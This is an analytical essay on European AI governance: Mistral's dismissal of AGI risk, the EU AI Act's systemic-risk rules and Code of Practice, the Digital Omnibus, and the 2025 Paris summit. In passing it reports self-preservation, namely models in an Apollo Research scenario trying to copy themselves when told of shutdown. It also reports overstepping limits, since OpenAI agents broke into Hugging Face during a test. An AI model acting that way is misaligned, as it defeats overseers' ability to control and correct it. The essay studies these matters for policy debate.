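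So Mensch's case depends on the next version being much better than the last. If it were only slightly better, Europe could save its billions and use older models. Mensch has accordingly begun to describe AI in grand terms. After the suspension, he wrote that AI was about to become "the major source of leverage and power in the world", as oil was in the 20th century. His co-founder and chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, went further in May. According to tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi*, he said that AGI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon and that Europe must have access to it. Lample expected it to bring major discoveries, perhaps including a cure for cancer. Two years earlier, Mensch had dismissed AGI as something an atheist couldn't believe in.

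Mistral could consistently argue that AI, like oil, can be enormously powerful and still remain under its operators' control. On that view, the Americans are right about what AI will be able to do but wrong that people might lose control of it. This position would preserve most of what Mensch says about dependence, but it would give up much of the argument that American claims are marketing, because it concedes that at least the forecasts of very powerful AI are more than a sales pitch.

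Mensch told the inquiry that current models can orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. In The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he claims that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. If he is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was, but the dangerous ability is more widespread than Anthropic said. Downloading an open-weight model protects a French ministry from Washington, but it also means that Mistral cannot stop customers from using the model if someone later discovers that it is dangerous.

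A July 2026 column in Semafor makes a different European case. The columnist thinks Amodei means what he says about existential danger, and recalls that some physicists dismissed atomic energy as "merest moonshine" while others correctly feared a weapon. But he thinks the danger should not stop Europe from developing its own safe AI industry. Mensch could therefore argue for European models without denying the risks.

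### Whether the rules would keep newcomers out

The incumbency argument can be tested, because it implies that rules written for extreme risks will burden small developers. Mensch complained in 2023 that the draft AI Act contained no criterion for deciding which models were "highly capable". He thought the least absurd method was to test the finished model, and the next best was to set a threshold for computing power. The final Act relies mainly on such a threshold. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties.

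A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in training as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text. Mistral's first model had seven billion weights. Training it on ten trillion pieces of text, a figure chosen for illustration, would have taken 4.2 × 10²³ operations, about 4% of the limit. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the limit.

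Reaching the limit would take about seven million hours on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A start-up with a few million euros could not afford this, so it would not face the extra duties. Nor would the much larger number of companies that only build applications on other people's models. Mistral could now afford to reach the limit, having raised €3 billion in September 2026, more than two hundred times the estimated cost.

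Medium-sized companies have a better complaint. If the extra duties cost every provider above the limit $10 million a year, that would be 2.5% of Mistral's annualised revenue but 0.04% of OpenAI's, based on Stanford HAI's comparison. The burden is unequal, as Mensch predicted, but it would have to be many times heavier to drive Mistral out of the market. Mensch also told his Berlin audience that Europe's problem was its companies' balance sheets, because they lacked the capital and computing power to train sophisticated models. If he is right, American companies would keep most of their advantage even if Brussels repealed the Act.

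The effect of Amodei's proposed slowdown on competition depends on who has to obey it. If Mistral is a year behind, it can halve the gap while only the leaders stop for six months, but if everybody stops, the gap stays the same and the leaders keep their customers. TecnoAndroid took "Don't pace" as the reply of a company that suspects everybody would have to stop. But Mensch could have asked for an exemption for companies below some level of ability, which a follower that thought only of its market share should have welcomed. Perhaps he thinks regulators would draw the line in the wrong place, or sees no danger that would justify a pause.

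Even if a rule favours incumbents, the risk it addresses may be real. Aviation rules favour manufacturers that can afford test flights, but untested aircraft still crash. When a rule gives large companies an advantage, legislators can reduce the paperwork for small ones or pay for the tests. They need to abandon the rule only if its benefits are too small.

### Mistral's own motives

Mensch says his rivals' warnings serve their business. His denials also serve Mistral's business, since the company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to comply with stricter rules on models, and lobbied on the AI Act. In *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God* (2024), Al-Sibai noted that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, owned shares in Mistral while lobbying the EU to loosen its rules.

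Mistral also makes money from the remedies Mensch recommends. In his September interview, he said that companies needed better systems to monitor and contain agents, and that Mistral supplies such systems to its customers. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) presents sovereignty as a commercial service and describes plans for up to one gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Mensch also uses the language of catastrophe, warning on a company website about European policy that without action Europe risks economic decline, surveillance and "even the erosion of our democratic freedoms". Kristian Kersting mocked the Americans for the same pattern, in which a company describes a terrible danger and offers itself as the protection.

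Mensch's denials should count for as little as AGI forecasts from company heads. If there were a 95% chance that he would call extreme risks science fiction when they were imaginary, and an 80% chance when they were real, a listener who thought them 30% likely to be real should lower that only to about 27% after hearing him. Mensch may well be right, but people who discount Amodei because he has something to sell have the same reason to discount Mensch.

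His admissions deserve more weight, though fewer of them go against his interests than it seems. Conceding that agents behave unpredictably helps to sell monitoring, and saying that Mistral's models can find the same flaws as Mythos helps to sell the models. But he also wrote in June, "Today, we do not yet own the best language models", although he was negotiating to raise about €3 billion and had good reason not to say so.

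Mistral's models also perform poorly against the danger that Mensch considers real. The Next Web cites a study by Estonian researchers which found that open-weight models were the weakest at filtering out Russian disinformation. Mistral's best model ranked around 47th out of 60. France has promised every civil servant an assistant that runs on Mistral's technology. A French chatbot that repeats foreign propaganda might influence its users' opinions much as one controlled by a foreign company might.

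### Where the rights groups disagree

Mensch and the rights groups both distrust talk of AGI, think that talk of extinction draws attention from more immediate harms, and fear the power of a few American companies. But the AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) rejects the "narrow and poorly defined motivations of competitiveness and sovereignty" behind plans for a European AI industry. The institute, a New York research organisation that studies the industry's power, wants policy to challenge concentrated power in technology and to benefit the public and the planet. Mensch's French company, with government contracts and a valuation above €21 billion, would not obviously serve those aims. In December 2026 Mensch and the heads of seven other large companies signed a pledge at the Élysée Palace with political leaders from six countries. According to CursDeGuvernare's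 *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos vor să*, the companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy. AI Now would presumably ask who decided that Europe needed this kind of AI.

They also disagree about regulation, mainly over whether to regulate the model itself. In 2023 Mensch supported strict rules on uses of AI, which could in principle cover a welfare office that scores applicants by nationality, a practice Amnesty wants to ban. But AlgorithmWatch wants urgent governance of highly capable models, whereas Mensch compared them to programming languages and thought nothing in their behaviour justified new rules. When Mistral's first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main competitors refused to do, he told a Sifted conference that "it was not a mistake".

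The comparison with programming languages has become harder to defend as Mensch has described the danger of AI's influence. In 2024 he said that AI models were "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" and that French and American values differed. A programming language has no values and does not influence how people vote. If developers' training choices can sway an election, a rule that applies only to the companies using the finished model will not cover those developers.

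Mensch argued in a 2023 post that application makers who had to meet safety rules would demand better models, and that providers would compete to supply them. That could work for a large bank that can test several models and switch. But if a small welfare office's chatbot gave worse advice to foreigners, the office would struggle to find the cause, because Mistral published its models' weights but did not yet develop them fully in the open, as Mensch acknowledged in the same post.

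## What the EU AI Act regulates, and whose view it reflects

Mensch wanted the law to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. The AI Act regulates both, so it does not fit the common claim that it reflects European disbelief in AGI. People who make this claim correctly point out that most of the Act deals with ordinary decisions such as hiring and lending, and that it never mentions AGI. But the rules on uses date from 2021, before the public argument about AGI, and the rules that legislators added after the warnings of 2023 cover the most powerful models.

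### The rules on uses

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates uses of AI more strictly the more harm they could do. Article 5 bans eight practices, including using AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions or to exploit their age, disability or poverty for the same purpose. It also bans predicting solely from a personality profile that someone will commit a crime, reading employees' or pupils' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and certain kinds of social scoring. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

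The next level is "high-risk" AI, which is legal but comes with duties. It covers safety components of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, if an outside body has to check the product. It also covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, border control, the courts and access to public benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before selling it.

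The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how these duties could work. The list of high-risk uses covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The Dutch model only chose which applications a civil servant would check, so the tax office's lawyers might have argued that it only prepared human decisions. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, but never a system that profiles people. The harder question might be whether the software counts as AI, because the Act's definition excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A hand-written checklist that added points for foreign citizenship could do the same damage without being covered by the Act, although discrimination law would still apply.

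Transparency duties apply to other systems. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so software can detect them, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

### Where the design came from

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost two years before the pause letter. The proposal already contained bans, duties for high-risk uses and transparency rules, but it had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

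The reason is mostly the laws on which the Commission modeled the Act. The EU has long regulated products through the New Legislative Framework. The manufacturer of a toy or a lift checks it against safety requirements, sometimes with an outside inspector, and then attaches the CE mark that allows its sale throughout the EU. The AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI and extends it to cover risks to fundamental rights. Its opening recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, cite the product rules and the Charter of Fundamental Rights together.

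Product law depends on knowing what a product is for. Inspectors can test a lift because everyone agrees that it should carry people up and down safely. The Act therefore regulates most systems according to their "intended purpose", which the provider states in its instructions and advertising. A model that can write poems, sort job applications and find software flaws has no single purpose, so it fitted badly into this scheme. An official who firmly believed in AGI could have written the same proposal, because this was how the EU regulated products.

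Disbelief may still have made the omission easier. The Act cites the ethics guidelines that a group of experts wrote for the Commission in 2019. In a footnote on long-term concerns, the experts noted that many people considered AGI and superintelligence unrealistic. But they also recommended reassessing such concerns regularly because the consequences could be so great, a position closer to agnosticism than to disbelief.

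### What 2023 added

EU governments had begun to deal with general-purpose AI before the AGI warnings. In their negotiating position of December 2022, they proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but still based those duties on whether customers might put the systems to high-risk uses.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, including its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published an open letter in direct reply to the pause letter of March. They did not support a pause and found some of the pause letter's statements too alarmist, but they agreed with its main message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules in the Act for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to call a world summit.

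Benifei, an Italian social democrat, explained Parliament's priorities that July in an interview with Peter Vanham for a *Fortune* newsletter, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). Vanham asked whether he shared Sam Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei answered that the existential risks "are there" and that people should neither underestimate nor "over-debate" them. When Vanham pressed him, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios". He objected to the extinction debate if it distracted from the problems consumers already faced. He listed mass surveillance, predictive policing, defamatory deepfakes and discrimination in hiring as the Act's targets.

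This distraction argument, from the man who knew the Act best, is the best evidence for the common claim. But Benifei accepted that the extreme risks existed and ranked them below other dangers, and he had already promised rules for powerful models. Parliament's position, adopted in June, required developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It treated powerful models as something to regulate but described their dangers in the older language of rights.

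The companies most associated with warnings of extinction were meanwhile asking for lighter rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the threat. Google and Microsoft also argued that the burden of compliance should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses. This lobbying counts against the incumbency argument, because a company that hoped heavy regulation would shut out its rivals had little reason to oppose it. A critic could reply that OpenAI wanted a different kind of regulation. Altman had recommended licences for the most powerful models to the US Senate, and licences might exclude newcomers more effectively than paperwork would.

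In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly removed the rules on models. In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the danger lay in applications rather than in the technology. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were then Europe's best hopes of competing with OpenAI, and both had lobbied against binding rules. The governments said they were concerned about innovation. The paper is poor evidence of what they believed about AGI, because a government that expected AGI soon might have been even more eager to protect a national developer.

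The negotiators reached a deal in December. It imposed some binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and more on providers of the most capable ones. The three governments lost the argument over penalties, but the deal left much of the detail to codes of practice, which companies would help write.

### Systemic risk

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. The model does not have to match a human at any of them. Its provider must document how it built and tested the model, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

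The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also affect the EU market significantly, either because a model reaches so many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

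This standard is relative to the best models of the day, so legislators did not have to decide whether AGI was possible. The rules will still cover the best models if progress stops, and they will also cover AGI if a company builds it.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training ends. It can argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

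The threshold will gradually cover the wrong models unless the Commission adjusts it. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, a model as good as GPT-4 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations three years later, a quarter of the threshold. If GPT-4 could help someone make a weapon, the later model could too, even though it would no longer be among the most advanced. The threshold would also cover more and more models far from the frontier as large training runs became ordinary. The Act gives the Commission power to change the threshold for such reasons.

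Article 55 sets out four extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for such work. Safety advocates might least want a gap here, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But Article 55 explicitly requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It isn't clear how these provisions fit together, and a court may have to decide how far providers' duties apply to work inside a laboratory.

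### Recital 110

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is the clearest evidence against the claim that the Act reflects disbelief in AGI. Its examples of systemic risk include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, and breaches of privacy.

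People who thought loss of control was a fantasy would probably not have included it in the recital. But the recital does not endorse the most extreme forecasts, and it does not mention human extinction. The largest disaster it mentions is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", or a whole field of activity or community.

Most of this language came from elsewhere, though the recital refers only loosely to "international approaches". The phrase about control and human intent comes from the declaration governments signed at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The passages on self-replication and the chain reaction closely follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. Self-replication had also appeared that July in voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other American companies made to the White House. The EU therefore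 wrote into its law a fear that American companies had helped to put on the international agenda. The governments of France, Germany and Italy had approved the same words in the G7 code, so the EU was not simply following those companies, although someone who distrusts them could call the law's wording proof of their influence.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, on an independent website about the Act, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret a law's articles. A provider that ignored the risk of self-replication might break Article 55, and Recital 110 would help the Commission argue that it had.

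### The fight over the Code of Practice

Since Article 55 gives no list of risks to assess, much depends on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and sixteen more for those whose models posed systemic risk. The drafters seem to have concentrated on systemic risk, though the sixteen commitments applied only to a handful of companies.

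The Code's ranking of risks caused the most dispute. The first draft, of November 2024, put large-scale discrimination on the main list of systemic risks. By the third, in March 2025, the drafters had moved it to a second list of risks that providers could choose to consider. Rights groups complained that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. Benifei and other legislators who had negotiated the Act also protested to the Commission that the Code would narrow a law that Parliament and governments had already agreed on.

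The final version of July 2025 was a compromise. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other systemic risks their model may pose. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), for each major decision, such as releasing a model, a company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, then pays particular attention to the four specified ones. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and its signatories accept that assessment continues throughout a model's life.

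The difference matters when a company would rather not find a risk. It has to assess loss of control even if its managers think the idea absurd, but it has to assess discrimination further only if it first decides that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Suppose a model gives foreigners slightly worse advice about benefits. Its provider could argue that much simpler software has discriminated too, so the risk isn't "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models, as the Act's definition requires. This is a respectable legal argument, and it may explain why the drafters demoted discrimination. The rights groups could answer that Recital 110 names discrimination expressly, and that a biased model becomes more dangerous as thousands of businesses build on it.

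Critics of AGI talk saw the result as a victory for the safety side, and Ruschemeier's title refers to the "capture" of EU regulation. They have a point about the ranking, which reverses Benifei's priorities of 2023. But only one of the four specified risks is about AI escaping control, and even that doesn't require AGI, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. Among the other risks, people can misuse existing models for cyberattacks, and manipulation is close to what Mensch calls the real danger.

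The rights groups mostly blamed industry. The day before the Commission published the Code, dozens of organisations signed the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The letter notes long-standing criticism that companies had heavily influenced the Code, and mentions a complaint to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International signed it, as did The Future Society, which works on risks from advanced AI. The two camps could therefore act together when they thought the whole Act was in danger.

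The Code can reflect both industry influence and a victory for the safety side. The leading American developers were already testing their models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities under their own policies, so a code focused on those tests required relatively little extra work from them. Checking for discrimination in many languages and countries would have been newer to them. The list of signatories also fits this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. By signing, Mistral committed to assessing the risk of loss of control, which its chief executive considers science fiction.

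### What applies and what waits

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, changed the order in which Europeans get the AI Act's protections. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by a year, but kept the original dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

| Rules | Main concern | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
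| The eight original bans | Present harms | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | Both | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine providers of those models | Both | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes | Present harms | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market | Present harms | 2 December 2026 |
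| High-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | Present harms | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Product safety | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. A provider that refuses, or that breaks the rules, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's $25 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $750 million. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

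The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over many finished systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that built its underlying model. The office's inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The recitals call for the office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but don't specify how many.

Forty rights groups opposed the Omnibus in an open letter, published by Amnesty International as *Safeguard the AI Act*. They told the negotiators that it would leave people without timely protection from high-risk AI. They also complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, and that equality and data protection bodies would find it harder to get documents directly from companies. The groups fared better on public registration, which the Commission had wanted to let companies skip if they judged their own systems not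 to be high-risk. The final law keeps this duty in a simplified form.

The same law strengthened some protections against present harms. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. It also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in their systems, under strict conditions. Without such data, an auditor who suspects that a system treats people of foreign descent worse often cannot prove it.

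Legislators said they postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. They did not say they were making time for AGI, so the delay is not good evidence for the distraction argument. According to the 5Rights letter, industry was largely responsible for the late standards and was then using them as a reason for delay. The rules for frontier models were also easier to start on time, because one office in Brussels can supervise a few large developers, whereas high-risk AI involves thousands of companies and 27 national administrations.

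For people who put present harms first, the Act still addresses the wrong risks first. A welfare office that buys a new system to score benefit claimants in 2026 has to obey discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. If the system is already on the market by then and its design stays the same, those duties may apply even later, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. OpenAI, however, already has to assess whether people could lose control of its newest model, and the Commission can fine it if it does not.

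## The 2025 Paris summit and its move away from safety

In February 2025, while companies and rights groups were arguing over which risks the Code of Practice should put first, France hosted an international AI summit that spent very little time on extreme risks. The two earlier summits in the series had concentrated on safety. The change suited people who thought that talk of AGI and extinction had gone too far, and the Paris summit roughly shows what governments discuss when they set those topics aside.

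### What Paris was supposed to deliver

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited attendance to 100 people from 30 countries, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The governments' declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm, and a handful of companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Bletchley also led to a panel of scientists who would write an International AI Safety Report, modeled on the UN's climate assessments. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, calls Bletchley unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that companies might build AGI.

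In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, China, France and elsewhere promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their systems. They were to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, explaining which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Governments and companies also expected to define "red lines" at the summit, meaning levels of risk that would require an international response.

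Some people did not want France to continue this work. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who had attended the Bletchley summit, thought its focus on existential risk "was really problematic". During that summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, had asked whether losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an elderly man.

### Five themes and a slogan

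France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Under trust, which included safety, the organisers planned to discuss cybersecurity, malicious use, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They also promised to "take stock" of the companies' voluntary commitments. The agenda did not include the risk of an AI system escaping human control. Sessions ran in parallel, so delegates who spent the day in those on jobs or culture could miss the discussion of safety.

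Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. She had earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s, then moved into telecommunications because she did not expect AI to affect society any time soon, a misjudgement she later joked about. When an interviewer asked before the summit about the item missing from the agenda, she answered, "There's no evidence of that risk today". She said that Bletchley took place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, when "there was a bit of a science fiction moment".

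She used the phrase twice more. In her introduction to the press kit, she wrote that the organisers wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and described a week of showing people what AI could do. Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying at the opening ceremony on 10 February that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI's applications.

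Ó hÉigeartaigh took the opening address as a dismissal of existential risk. Bouverot's reported sentence does not mention existential risk, but her interview makes this a fair interpretation. In the interview she also made a more careful claim than the slogan, that there is no evidence of such a risk today. A government can still prepare for a risk without current evidence, whereas nobody prepares for science fiction. Her claim was already open to dispute. In December 2024, the British group Apollo Research had reported that leading models, told in a fictional scenario that they would be shut down, sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server. The scenario was artificial and the attempts failed, so the experiment did not show that a model could escape, but it did give the organisers evidence to discuss.

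Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "Science, not Science Fiction", Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The phrase was not particularly French, since Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, ended her opening keynote by calling for science and not science fiction, according to Wright's attendee account, *The Paris AI Action Summit*. Li says in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) that she had already made the point in the Financial Times. She wanted governments to learn what the technology is before they regulate it.

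Shortly before the summit, about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The summit relegated discussion of it to what Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a back room. The trade body techUK nevertheless counts the report among the summit's results in *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, which gives the hosts too much credit for a report that came out at about the same time.

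Many of the companies had kept their Seoul promise, according to CSIS, but none presented its safety framework at the summit itself. Participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around Paris. On the official stage, the companies talked about innovation and new products. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that Sundar Pichai of Google told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

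The summit's move away from safety fits poorly with the argument that warnings of catastrophe are marketing. If such warnings sold AI, companies would likely have used them in front of heads of government and investors, and a host who wanted investment would likely have let them. Instead, the companies and the host behaved as if talk of danger would put buyers off. A defender of the argument could reply that companies choose their message for the audience, and that this audience already wanted to buy. Dario Amodei, however, kept to his usual message and called the summit a "missed opportunity".

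### The declaration

The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is short and non-binding. It lists six priorities: making AI accessible; ensuring that it is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; shaping the future of work; making AI sustainable; and cooperating on governance.

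The signatories gave safety one paragraph. They wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. The only danger they named in that paragraph was to "information integrity". They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, weapons or the International AI Safety Report. CSIS goes slightly too far in suggesting that AI safety had disappeared from the official documents. They still mentioned safety, but did not require any government or company to act on it.

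The sections on other subjects contain more activity, though little that anyone could enforce:

- On inclusion, nine countries, among them France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power, training and finance.
- On work, the signatories backed a network of observatories to study what AI does to jobs.
- On energy, they welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency and recorded that a summit had discussed the subject for the first time. They set no limit on electricity use and did not require companies to disclose it.

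The signatories also called for "global reflection" on issues including human rights, gender equality and consumer protection. The text does not contain the words "discrimination", "bias" or "surveillance".

Sources differ on how many signed the summit's statement. Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. The French presidency's list of 11 February, in *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), left out Cambodia, counted Estonia twice and added organisations such as UNESCO, the OECD and Hugging Face. According to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), officials had said that more countries might still sign. China and every EU member state signed.

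The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The American objections, known only from press reports, were to its emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

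Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He promised to talk about opportunity instead, and criticised European regulation. He also used the incumbency argument, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* says that he framed this as a matter of fairness but was really talking about antitrust. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just disproved the idea that safety advocacy is merely corporate protectionism, by nearly catching up with the leading companies at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek does show that talk of safety had failed to keep competitors out, but not whether anyone had intended it to.

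### Four explanations for the change

**Disbelief in extreme risk** is supported mainly by Bouverot's statements and the missing agenda item. It also explains better than the other explanations why the scientists did not get an hour in the main hall, which even a host who cared mostly about investment could easily have given them. The organisers presumably thought the subject did not deserve the time or would spoil the mood.

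Bouverot said her standard was scientific consensus, "whatever level of consensus is reached". Scientists had not agreed on how likely loss of control was, so this standard allowed her to leave it out. Bengio argued that the same disagreement called for the precautionary principle because the danger was so severe. Not all European academics sided with the organisers. Vincent Ginis, a professor in Brussels, compared the summit to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians ignore an approaching catastrophe because they have other interests.

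**French industrial policy** has the most evidence behind it. Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told investors on the first evening to choose France and Europe for AI, and said this was the purpose of the summit. He announced €109 billion of private investment, foreign and French, much of it for data centres. He offered 35 sites and spare nuclear electricity, and joked that while a friend across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", France could say "plug, baby, plug". He also urged European companies to buy European AI, and mentioned a deal that Peugeot and Citroën had completed that day with Mistral, whose chief executive was among the speakers calling for acceleration.

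Macron said the sum was on the same scale as recent American announcements, relative to market size. By population, he was about right. RUSI's Campos and Touzet convert the French figure to $112 billion, or roughly $1,650 per inhabitant, while OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project comes to about $1,470 per American. Both figures were promises, however, and the French state had spent only about €2.5 billion on its AI strategy since 2018.

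Macron promised to simplify regulation in the same speech and said that Europe had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". But he also told reporters, "There's a risk some decide to have no rules and that's dangerous", and then warned of the opposite risk, that Europe would give itself too many (OpenUK, *Academics and industry leaders Paris AI summit wishlists*, 2025). A president can say all this without holding any opinion about AGI, and someone who expected AGI in 2027 would have had even more reason to want the data centres in France.

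**American pressure** is the weakest of the four explanations for the programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that Washington had insisted the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The published text refers to the UN several times and includes a passage on energy and the environment. If the Americans made these demands, France met at most one of them, and it may not have wanted to mention existential risk anyway.

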